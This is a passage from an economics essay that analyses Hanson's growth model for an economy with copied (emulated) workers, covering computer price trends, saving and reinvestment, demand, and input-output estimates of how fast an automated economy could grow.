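C is consumption and P is the cost of a computer. Hanson treats a copied worker as a computer that does a person's job, so it also costs P. P falls at a constant rate p, no matter how many computers people buy.

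Someone who buys a computer today loses money as cheaper ones come out. The computer has to earn enough each year to cover that loss as well as interest:

yearly earnings of a computer = (interest rate + p) × P

If computer prices halve every two years, p is 0.35. At an interest rate of 6 percent, a computer has to earn about 41 percent of its price each year. Once copied workers can earn that much, investors keep building them, which holds the wage at that level.

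### Deriving the growth rate

With a constant interest rate, other capital grows at the same rate g as output. Spending on computers also grows at g, but each dollar buys more computers every year, so the number of computers grows at g + p. Before copied workers exist, labor grows only as fast as the human population, at rate n. Technology improves at rate a. Adding up the contributions, each weighted by its exponent, gives:

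g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p)

Once investors build copied workers, the labor force grows as fast as the number of computers:

g = a + βg + (α + γ)(g + p)

Solving each equation for g gives the two growth rates:

before copying: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after copying: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

As in Solow's model, the saving rate does not appear in either formula.

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Labor's exponent, α, is much lower than the two thirds of income that goes to wages, because he counts education and training as capital. Population grows 1.5 percent a year, technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Before copying, growth is 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and ordinary computers account for about 40 percent of technological progress. After copying, growth is 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45 percent a year.

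| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No copied workers | 4.3 percent | 16 years |
| Copied workers can do every job | 45 percent | 18 months |
| Jobs reserved for humans keep an exponent of 0.05 | 31 percent | 27 months |
| Every job, with all three exponents a fifth higher | 152 percent | under 6 months |

In the last row, Hanson lowers the growth rate of technology so that the economy without copied workers still doubles about every 16 years. The shorter doubling time with copied workers therefore comes from weaker diminishing returns, not from faster growth to begin with.

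### What makes growth faster

Copying makes the formula's numerator five times larger, because falling computer prices now apply to the whole labor force instead of just the 2 percent of production that ordinary computers account for. It also cuts the denominator by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, because investment can now increase labor too.

Falling computer prices matter more. If computers stopped getting cheaper on the day copying began, growth would stay at 4.3 percent (0.01 / 0.23). In an economy where computer prices had never fallen, copying would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. The copied-worker economy can grow 6.5 percent a year from accumulation alone, but only because it has constant returns.

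The baseline economy shows the same effect once it includes land. With a land share of 20 percent, it eventually grows 6.7 percent a year if the cost of a copy stays constant. If that cost instead halves every two years, long-run growth is (0.0133 + 0.53 × 0.35) / 0.2, or about 99 percent a year, where 0.53 is the exponent on workers.

The growth rate then depends on how much of a copied worker's cost falls as fast as the cost of computing. Hanson's most detailed version separates hardware from software and lets only hardware get cheaper at the fast rate. If half the spending on computers and copied workers in the main example goes to things whose prices hold steady, such as robot bodies and buildings, growth after copying drops from 45 to 25 percent. These steady prices would matter less for an emulation that works entirely at a desk than for one that lays bricks.

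### How close to constant returns the model must come

In Hanson's example the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. Hanson acknowledged that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. The table shows results when all three exponents are raised in proportion and technology is adjusted, as Hanson did, to keep growth before copying at 4.3 percent.

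| Sum of the exponents | Extra output from doubling all inputs | Doubling time after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 71 percent | 18 months |
| 0.924 | 90 percent | 5.5 months |
| 0.95 | 93 percent | 3.5 months |
| 0.985 | 98 percent | 1 month |
| 0.99 | 99 percent | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 100 percent | no steady rate |

A sum of 0.95 corresponds to the 5 percent share for land that Trammell and Korinek use. By that standard, Hanson's figure of 18 months is cautious, but monthly doubling would require removing most of the remaining drag to bring the sum to about 0.985. No available measurement can distinguish 0.985 from 0.95 or from 1, so the formula allows monthly doubling without giving much reason to expect it. Hanson's later monthly forecast came mainly from comparing past eras of growth.

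### When technology improves with experience

Hanson also tried a version in which people learn by producing. General technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper as people accumulate experience with them. Hanson set the exponents for these two effects at φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduces the original growth rate and the original fall in computer prices. With this value of ψ, each doubling of experience with computers cuts their cost by 46 percent.

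The growth formula becomes:

g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here α covers only the work that people still do, and γ covers all the work that computers do, including that of copied workers. Without copying, the denominator is about 0.09. Moving one percentage point of work from people to computers raises γ by 0.01, and dividing by 1 − ψ increases that to 0.09, which is enough to reduce the denominator to about zero.

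When α falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. The same change in the main model shortens it only to 14 years. When α reaches 0.24, the denominator turns negative and no steady growth rate exists. Growth keeps accelerating because people use more computers as they get cheaper, and the added experience lowers their price further.

This version is hard to take literally. Electronic computers did not exist in the early 1930s, and by the end of the 1990s they accounted for more than 4 percent of American business income, according to the figures Jones and Tonetti use. That is several times the critical shift, yet growth did not explode. Either learning is weaker than Hanson's exponents imply or it weakens as experience accumulates. Hanson used this version mainly to show how cautious the fixed-pace assumption was, and kept that assumption for the rest of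 the paper.

If learning explains all of an economy's technological progress, and 1.5 percent population growth leads to 4.3 percent output growth, then output must already feed back strongly into technology. A model calibrated to match these growth rates starts near the threshold of explosive growth, so small errors in its exponents determine whether it predicts explosive growth.

### Machines take over one job after another

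In the simplest model, copied workers can suddenly do any job. Hanson's second model replaces this with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Every job complements every other. At any time there is a border. Computers do all the jobs below it, people do all the jobs above it, and at the border both cost the same for the same work:

wage = human advantage at the border × yearly earnings of a computer

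The border moves up as computers get cheaper relative to people. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile of jobs than at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22 percent a year. Machines then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years.

The four years follow from the condition at the border. To take the harder jobs, computers have to overcome a human advantage three times as large. Labor's share of income also falls to a third of what it was, which lowers wages and makes people harder to undercut. Output per person therefore has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a computer. This ratio grows at a continuous rate of 57 percent a year, so a ninefold increase takes 3.9 years. If output per person grew only as fast as it did before copying, 2.8 percent a year, the transition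 would take about six years.

Hanson's later article in IEEE Spectrum describes the range of jobs as a landscape, where rising water covers the jobs that machines do best. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Emulations have roughly the same relative abilities as people, so for them much of the landscape is a plateau that floods almost at once. If the human advantage were the same in every job, the transition in the example would take about two years instead of four.

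### Why wages fall

Wages rise while computers do few jobs, because each computer complements the people doing the other jobs. Once copied workers set the wage, wages fall because copied workers keep getting cheaper. With a constant interest rate, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years.

The labor force grows at g + p, or about 80 percent a year, while output grows 45 percent. Consumption per worker falls if the count includes copied workers. Hanson compares this with Thomas Malthus's theory of population, in which the population grows until wages barely cover survival. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that he expects a copied worker to earn enough to rent a tiny body, a few cubic centimeters of space, a few watts of power and a network connection. These running costs would eventually stop the fall in wages, although the growth model leaves them out.

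People could still become rich by owning capital. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income per person grows about 43 percent a year while their wages become negligible. If jobs reserved for people keep an exponent of 0.05, a sudden switch would still cut the average wage by four fifths, but wages would then grow about 30 percent a year and exceed their old level in under six years. In the second model, wages can also keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs grows without limit.

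How fast wages fall depends on the interest rate. Under constant returns, cheaper copies raise the return on all capital, so a copy has to earn a larger fraction of its falling price. In Trammell and Korinek's formula for this case, wages grow at the growth rate of technology minus equipment's share times the rate at which copies improve. In the baseline economy, with the cost of copies halving every two years, this is 1.3 percent minus a third of 35 percent, so wages fall about 10 percent a year, much more slowly than in Hanson's model.

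### Three reasons for faster growth

The 2008 IEEE Spectrum article presents the model's argument without equations. First, factories can make copied workers much faster than families and schools can produce human ones, which Hanson thought could easily double or quadruple growth rates. Second, the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, and the cost of machine workers would fall at the same rate. Third, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster than they have in the past.

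The first reason corresponds to the smaller denominator in the growth formula. This alone raises growth by a factor of only 1.5 in Hanson's main example, but growth in the baseline economy, which has constant returns and steadily improving technology, rises from 3 percent to 7.9 percent just after its surge of copying. The estimate of a doubling or quadrupling is therefore reasonable if returns are close to constant. The second reason corresponds to the larger numerator, and the third to the version of the model with learning. Both depend on how computer prices change.

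### Have computer prices kept falling?

Hanson's assumption about arithmetic has held up well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the Nvidia processors that do most AI work, using models released between 2007 and 2025. The number of 16-bit calculations a dollar buys rose 40.8 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI found slightly faster growth more recently. Performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 rose 49 percent a year after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Nearly all of that improvement came after the middle of 2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

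Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar rose only 9 to 11 percent a year, and that the data transfer speed a dollar buys rose 5 to 8 percent a year. A brain emulation has to store the state of a very large number of connections and read it constantly, so memory could account for much of its cost. The table shows the results of using each trend in Hanson's formula with the other numbers unchanged.

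| Trend in the cost of a copied worker | Growth after copying | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.3 percent | 16 years |
| Follows memory capacity, 9 percent a year | 14 percent | 4.8 years |
| Follows 16-bit arithmetic, 41 percent a year | 45 percent | 19 months |
| Follows recent AI chips, 49 percent a year | 51 percent | 16 months |

Electricity is less of a problem than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt improved even faster than performance per dollar. But both studies measure a chip's peak performance, and real programs often run well below that because the processor has to wait for data.

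Prices also respond to demand, which Hanson's model rules out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, though the chip first shipped in 2022. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. In June, The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026) described memory whose price had risen from $100 to $300 in six months.

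The shortage later eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply late in the year. Even so, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, up from $1.35 two years earlier. In Hanson's model, it would have fallen to about 66 cents. The comparison is rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month, but the rent clearly moved in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

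A shortage of a year or two would not matter much to a trend that lasts decades, but copying would create a far larger surge in demand. In Hanson's example, the number of computers must grow 2.2-fold every year. The chip industry has managed similar growth, but from a small base. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of American output. Investment in computers and copied workers could reach 27 percent of output in Hanson's example, and chip makers could not meet that demand by diverting capacity from phones and laptops.

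The same figures test the third reason. With Hanson's learning exponent of 0.89, a 2.5-fold annual increase in computing should halve its cost about every ten months. Epoch AI's price data show a halving every 20 months, which implies an exponent of about 0.44. The true value could be higher, since AI chips also benefit from experience with other computers, whose numbers have grown more slowly. If 0.44 is right and general learning makes up the difference in past growth, steady growth in the learning version ends after about five percentage points of work move from people to computers, instead of one. Full copying still makes growth accelerate without limit at that value.

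### Building time and wear

Hanson assumes that machines never wear out and that buyers can use them as soon as they pay. As in Solow's model, adding wear at a constant rate doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Falling prices already impose a similar cost on owners, since a computer in the model loses 29 percent of its value every year.

The assumption of instant production is less realistic. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to come online until August or September. A constant delay doesn't change Hanson's long-run growth rate either, because the machines that arrive today were ordered from an economy growing at the same rate. But if every kind of capital took a year to arrive and people invested the same fraction of output, the economy would eventually run about four years behind the path with instant production. The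 lag is roughly the delay divided by 0.23, the amount by which the exponents add up to less than one.

That division makes delays much more damaging near constant returns. When the exponents add up to 0.985, the divisor is 0.015, and a one-month delay puts the economy more than five years behind. That is over 60 doublings for an economy that doubles monthly, so the formula's long-run rate is almost no guide to how fast such an economy would grow. Its growth would depend instead on how much output people reinvest and how quickly machines can build more machines.

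## Whether enough output would be reinvested

An economy can double every month only if someone keeps spending nearly all its output on equipment and copies. The doubling times so far assume that people either consume nothing or keep saving 24 percent of output. Neither assumption is a forecast. In the baseline economy, copying raises the annual return on capital after depreciation from 6 percent to 43 percent, so people have a reason to save more. Copying also changes who earns the income.

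### How saving responds to the return on capital

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists now summarize the answer in the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − d) / η

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and r is the return on capital after depreciation. The discount rate d measures impatience. If d is 2 percent, people care 2 percent less about the same benefit if it comes a year later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

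The rule follows from a household's choice between spending a dollar now and investing it for a year. The invested dollar grows at rate r, but the value the household places on each dollar falls at rate d because of the wait, and at rate ηg because the household will be richer by then. If r is greater than d + ηg, the household gains by saving more, which lowers consumption now, raises it later and so increases g. The household stops adjusting its saving when r = d + ηg.

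In the original baseline economy, capital returns 6.1 percent and consumption per person grows 2 percent a year, which fits the rule if the discount rate is 2 percent and η is about 2. With the same preferences and a return of 43 percent, people would save 53 percent of output, and consumption would grow about 20 percent a year. The earlier figure of 6.5 percent growth assumes that saving stays at 24 percent, so it may be much too low.

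Most estimates of η lie between about 1 and 2. Raj Chetty argued in 2006 that values above 2 are hard to reconcile with how people's working hours respond to wages. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 economists in 2018, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The table uses a discount rate of 2 percent and applies this range to a return of 0.6 per year, a rough estimate for a fully automated economy based on American industrial data, and to the 8.3 per year that monthly doubling requires.

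| Return on capital | Doubling time, η = 1 | Doubling time, η = 1.35 | Doubling time, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per year | 14 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| 8.3 per year | 1 month | 1.4 months | 2 months |

An AK economy that reinvests all its output grows at rate r. When r is far above the discount rate, people reinvest a fraction close to 1/η of their income after depreciation. Ordinary preferences would therefore at most roughly halve growth.

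A risk of losing the investment, for example to war or confiscation, works like a higher discount rate. At a return of 0.6, a 20 percent yearly risk would lengthen the doubling time to between 22 and 44 months. The same risk would hardly matter at a return of 8.3, because investors would recover their money within weeks.

The fast end of the range requires an implausibly large cut in consumption at the start. If η is 1, households consume 2 percent of their wealth each year, whatever the return. In the baseline economy, they own equipment worth 3 and expect future wages worth about 0.75 today, so consumption would drop from 0.76 to 0.075, or by 90 percent. Consumption would take more than five years to recover. People with no savings couldn't make such a cut, and few others would want to. If η is 2, consumption rises slightly at once, so the slower growth rates are easier to believe.

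### Can falling saving rates stop acceleration?

If technology keeps improving, the return on capital keeps rising, and people might respond by saving a smaller share of their income. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't prevent acceleration as long as η stays below some fixed limit. They write the rule in terms of R, the amount that a dollar invested at the start has grown to by year t:

consumption in year t / consumption at the start = e^(−dt/η) × R^(1/η)

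When the return grows exponentially, R grows faster than any exponential. Raising R to the power 1/η slows this growth, but the result still grows faster than any exponential. Even if η were 10 and people reinvested only a tenth of their income, doubling the return would still roughly double the growth rate.

The exception is an η that rises without limit as people get richer. Extra consumption then loses its value so quickly that people won't wait for more of it, even when returns are enormous. Trammell and Korinek note that η would have to rise fast enough, but in the baseline economy a modest rise is sufficient. Suppose η increases by 0.1 percent whenever consumption increases by 1 percent, so that it only doubles when consumption grows a thousandfold. Growth would then settle at ten times the rate of technological improvement, or about 13 percent a year, instead of accelerating. We can't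 rule this out with today's data, because nobody has observed how people behave when they are a thousand times richer.

### Who earns the income, and how much they save

The Ramsey rule treats the population as one household that lives forever. But some people live mainly on wages and others on capital, and copying workers moves income from the first group to the second. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less, which suggests that total saving would rise. Other economists have studied the opposite case, in which retired people own most of the capital and are spending it.

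In the baseline economy, long-run growth depends on how much owners save. If owners save half their income and workers save 11 percent of theirs, total saving starts at 24 percent of output. As copies multiply, nearly all income goes to owners, so total saving approaches 50 percent and growth approaches 19 percent a year. If owners instead save 10 percent and workers 31 percent, total saving also starts at 24 percent, but growth eventually stops. Each dollar of equipment and copies produces 48 cents a year and loses 5 cents to wear, so owners must save at least 10.4 percent of their income to keep the stock growing.

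Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, studied an extreme version in which owners save nothing. People live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, save half their wages and invest the savings in machines and in their own skills. The old live on the income from both and consume all of it. Machines can replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive. In their example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

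| | Before | When machines improve | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

Output nearly triples at first, and the old consume the gain. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much, and the next generation inherits fewer machines and skills. Output stays above its original level, but the young and every later generation are worse off. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that a government can prevent this by taking about a fifth of the machines from the old when the machines improve, keeping them in use, and giving the young the income they produce. The young then save more, the stock of machines nearly doubles, and every generation gains.

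The same thing happens in the baseline economy if all saving comes from human wages. Workers would have to save 36 percent of their pay to produce the original saving rate of 24 percent, and copying permanently cuts their pay by about half. Output would level off only 43 percent above where it started, even though capital returned 43 percent a year.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, write that automation is unlikely to have such large effects when one infinitely lived household does all the saving. They also describe how the economy could avoid those effects when only the young save. If people still want some services that robots can't provide, cheap robot-made goods raise the relative price of those services and the wages of the people who provide them. Part of the robots' output is then reinvested through wages, and capital either shrinks or grows forever, as in an AK economy.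 With the values in their first simulation, including a saving rate of 30 percent, lasting growth requires robots to produce about 7.6 times their cost over a generation. Over 30 years, that is a compound return of about 7 percent a year, far below the return on copies in the baseline economy.

Outcomes in these models depend heavily on how much people save. Seth Benzell and colleagues modeled software that lasts longer and so reduces the demand for new programmers. In one of their simulations, according to Alex Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, national income rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its original level. It falls because the young save little and the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

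Owners would probably save more than these models assume. Wealthy people leave much of their capital to heirs, and companies reinvest profits before shareholders can spend them. Low saving is more likely to slow growth during the transition, when ordinary workers' retirement savings still pay for part of the investment.

### When automation can pay for itself

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs workers' savings. Their model has equipment, human workers and "artificial labor," which does the work of people but which owners can accumulate like capital. Copied workers are one example. Automation reaches what they call breakaway when:

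s_K × Y_K + s_C × Y_C ≥ I

Y_K is the income from equipment, Y_C is the income from artificial labor, and s_K and s_C are the fractions of those incomes that owners save. I is the investment needed to continue automating. It covers replacing worn-out equipment and artificial labor, maintaining technology that helps human workers, and automating more tasks at a required pace.

If copies can already do every job, the condition in the baseline economy is that owners save at least 10.4 percent of their income. The condition is harder to meet before then. In the original baseline, owners earn a third of output and replacing worn-out equipment takes 15 percent of output a year, so owners would have to save 45 percent of their income for replacement alone.

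Owners' savings may be enough for breakaway while people still do many essential tasks, or may fall short even when machines do almost everything. Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if the surplus does not shrink further whenever it is about to run out. If the stocks of equipment and artificial labor are constant at that point, automating another task must add at least as much to owners' saving as to the cost of continuing.

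Automation can help pay for itself even when it lowers total output. Automating a task moves income from workers to owners, and it reduces output if artificial labor is scarce or performs poorly. Even then, the shift in income can raise owners' savings by enough to pay for more automation, because the reinvestment condition counts only their savings.

In the model, a larger stock of artificial labor always increases its owners' savings, but its effect on workers depends on how easily it replaces them. Workers' income falls if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labor is above 1/α, where α is equipment's share of income. When that share is one third, the threshold is 3. The elasticity for copies that can do everything a person does is far higher, so these copies would reduce savings from wages.

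Edhan and Hellman also consider investors who can use workers' savings but pay extra for outside money. These investors may start to rely less on workers while the workers' savings are still worth using, because the investors expect wages to shrink and can't change their financing quickly.

These results are conditional, because Edhan and Hellman take the saving rates and the required pace of automation as given. Breakaway means only that owners could pay for further automation, and they might not choose to.

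### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that workers without wages can't buy what the machines produce. The writer Martin Ford argued that after widespread automation "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline," because workers are also the customers. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each per day, so together they use 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

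In a numerical version, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Output falls by almost half, even though prices drop 30 percent. But that calculation includes only consumer goods. Total demand also includes investment:

output = consumption + investment

When Imas adds investment, keeping output at its original level requires investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments. Copying would create such investments, since a dollar spent on equipment and copies in the baseline economy returns 43 cents a year. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 2, people in that economy save 53 percent of output. The objection is therefore strongest when automation reduces wages without making new capital much more profitable.

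In a very fast-growing economy, consumers would buy only a small share of output. With η at 1 and a return of 8.3 per year, they would buy about a quarter of one percent of it, and factories would sell nearly everything to other factories. Consumption would still double every month, as output does. Such fast growth requires reinvesting nearly all output, so low consumption relative to output would not be a sign that the economy was about to fail.

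A sudden loss of wages could still cause a slump along the way. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model workers who spend all their income and owners who also value wealth for its own sake. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and raises the amount the economy can produce by 10 percent. But if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls about 7 percent. Spending drops, and companies, expecting weak sales, invest too little to make up the difference.

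If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption eventually exceeds its original level. The interest rate needed for full employment also rises at first but later falls, possibly below zero, and central banks have trouble setting rates that low. Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that AI might strengthen demand if people expect it to bring faster growth.

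Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) similarly argues that this kind of trap requires very poor investment prospects. People who expect to be much richer would also start spending before the new income arrived. Neither response helps people who have lost their jobs and own nothing. Losses among better-paid workers could also matter. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) cites estimates that the top fifth of American earners do 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and office workers exposed to AI are overrepresented in that group.

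Investment can rise without consumption falling. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case in which automation raises output, consumption and the capital stock.

The harder version of the objection is that owners who have all they want and don't value wealth or power would have no reason to keep building machines, however high the physical return. This is again the case of a rising η. Imas doubts that people will run out of wants, because new products such as air conditioning and video games have repeatedly created new ones. But if consumption doubled every month, inventors would have to create new wants at the same pace.

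### Competition between investors and states

Growth doesn't require most owners to be patient, because patient owners come to hold most of the wealth. Suppose capital returns 0.6 per year and people who reinvest everything own 1 percent of it, while everyone else reinvests half their income. The first group would own half of all capital after about 15 years. At a return of 8.3 per year, it would take 13 months. As this group's share grew, the economy's average saving rate would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

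States have a similar reason to invest. If two countries start at the same size with a return of 0.6 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be ten times as large as the second in less than eight years. A government that feared its rival's army would find it hard to let its citizens consume output that could be reinvested. Military demand also has no natural limit, since each side wants to be stronger than the other.

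Competition between companies is a weaker reason to expect endless investment. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that competition can push companies to automate even when this shrinks their market. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the cost savings but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors. In an example where AI costs 30 percent of a wage, companies in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as they would if they decided together. The paper first assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the excess automation shrinks when they do. So companies probably wouldn't stop automating to protect their customers' incomes, but competing for a limited market gives them no reason to expand production without limit.

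Competition among investors and states would not guarantee enough reinvestment either. The patient investors' share grows only if governments let them keep their returns, and a government facing mass unemployment might tax capital heavily to support its citizens. It could still reinvest part of the revenue, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's remedy. Rival states could agree to limit their military buildup if each could check what the other was building. A state that wanted power might also build weapons rather than more factories if weapons gave it a greater advantage.

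### Copies that own themselves

In the cases considered so far, copied workers belong to someone else, who receives their earnings and decides how much to reinvest. A copy with the legal rights of a person could keep its wages and spend them. Workers of all kinds earn two thirds of output in the baseline economy. If copies consumed everything they earned, only the income from equipment would be left for investment, and growth could not exceed 11 percent a year, compared with 43 percent when owners reinvest everything.

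Suppose a copy owns itself but has to borrow the cost of its creation, which equals one year of the original human wage. It then earns 48 percent of that amount a year. If lenders require the market return of 43 percent and the copy sets aside 5 percent for wear, it has nothing left to spend. Investment would be almost unchanged, because lenders would receive what owners would have received. If the law canceled the debt, copies could spend their wages, but private investors would stop paying for new ones. Further copying would then depend on governments or on copies that chose to pay for others.

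The objection about missing customers would also be weaker if copies spent their own wages. Extra consumption is worth less to a person as they get richer, but a growing population of copies can consume more in total without any of them getting richer. Each new copy needs computing hardware, electricity and perhaps a body. If wages fell close to the cost of these, as Hanson expects, even copies that owned themselves would have little left to spend on anything else.

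## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

An economy can grow only as fast as its machines can build more machines, however much of their income owners reinvest. In the baseline economy, all equipment is a single good. But real equipment includes power plants, steel mills, trucks and machine tools, and making any of them takes most of the others. Von Neumann's 1937 model gives the fastest rate at which such a collection can expand.

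### Two industries that need each other

Suppose an economy consists of machine shops and power plants, robots do all the work, and nothing wears out. Machine shops worth $50 make $100 of machinery a year. Some of it becomes new machine shops and the rest becomes new power plants. Making $100 of machinery takes $20 of electricity, and power plants that generate $20 of electricity a year cost $100. So equipment worth $150 makes $100 of new equipment a year:

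growth rate = 100 / (50 + 100) = 0.67 per year

The economy doubles about once a year if a third of new machinery goes to machine shops and two thirds to power plants. With any other split, one industry outgrows the other and some of its capacity stands idle, so both have to grow at the same rate in the long run.

Either industry could grow faster if the other were free. With free electricity, machine shops would take half a year to make machinery worth their own cost, so they could grow at 2 per year. With free machine shops, power plants would take a year to generate the electricity needed to build an equal number of power plants, so they could grow at 1 per year. The longer of these two payback times limits the whole economy's growth to 1 per year. Machine shops ten times as productive would raise growth from 0.67 to 0.95 per year, but no improvement in them could raise it above 1. Halving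 the cost of power plants would raise growth to 1 per year, the same as making machine shops free.

Actual growth is below the ceiling because both industries draw on the same supply of machinery. With many industries, the output of every good has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

If nobody consumes anything and each good has one fixed recipe, this equation holds for every good at once with only one set of proportions among the industries and at only one growth rate, called the von Neumann growth rate.

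### American industry without workers

The data for a much larger version of this example already exist. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The American government still compiles them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Damon Binder (2026), uses the 2017 tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all its workers.

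Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The calculation covers 398 industries and adds government figures on each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. It also includes roads, water systems and public power plants, for a total capital stock of about $34 trillion. It assumes that every industry keeps using its 2017 methods, apart from replacing workers.

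Replacing workers with machines would be cheap compared with employing them. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000, since it needs much the same parts as a car. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, the robot would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For thinking, which requires computer chips, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 calculations a second would plausibly match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight chips could replace about 130 people who work normal hours. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and would pay for itself in about 17 days if each worker costs $70,000 a year.

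The table shows how the maximum growth rate changes as Binder adds one cost after another. Emergency operation means running plants day and night with realistic maintenance breaks, while the last column allows no breaks.

| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| After paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
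| After higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After production lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After people consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. It would double every 9 to 14 months with full reinvestment, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume as much as the Ramsey rule suggests. These figures come from the May 2026 revision, which made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered the growth rates moderately.

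The baseline economy with fixed recipes, free copies and full reinvestment grows at 0.28 per year, less than half of Binder's 0.61 under similar assumptions. Part of the gap comes from housing, which the baseline counts as equipment. Without housing, equipment is worth two years of output instead of three, and growth rises to 0.45. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a change in what the economy makes. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17 percent of output and metal production from 0.6 to 7 percent, while most consumer industries disappear.

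Robots and data centers make up only about 2 percent of that economy's output, so Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly. But in the series, tenfold costs in emergency operation cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to 18. This effect matters because Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000.

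The American rate is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American rate on those tables. The comparison leaves out China, the largest manufacturer. It also uses the same method for every country, so it would not reveal an error in that method.

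### Ore, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles every year soon has to mine poorer deposits. For metals, this barely slows growth, because mining them takes such a small share of total output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per ton, growth in emergency operation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Copper could become a harder limit once the economy is about ten times as large, when mines would be working ore with around 0.15 percent copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring.

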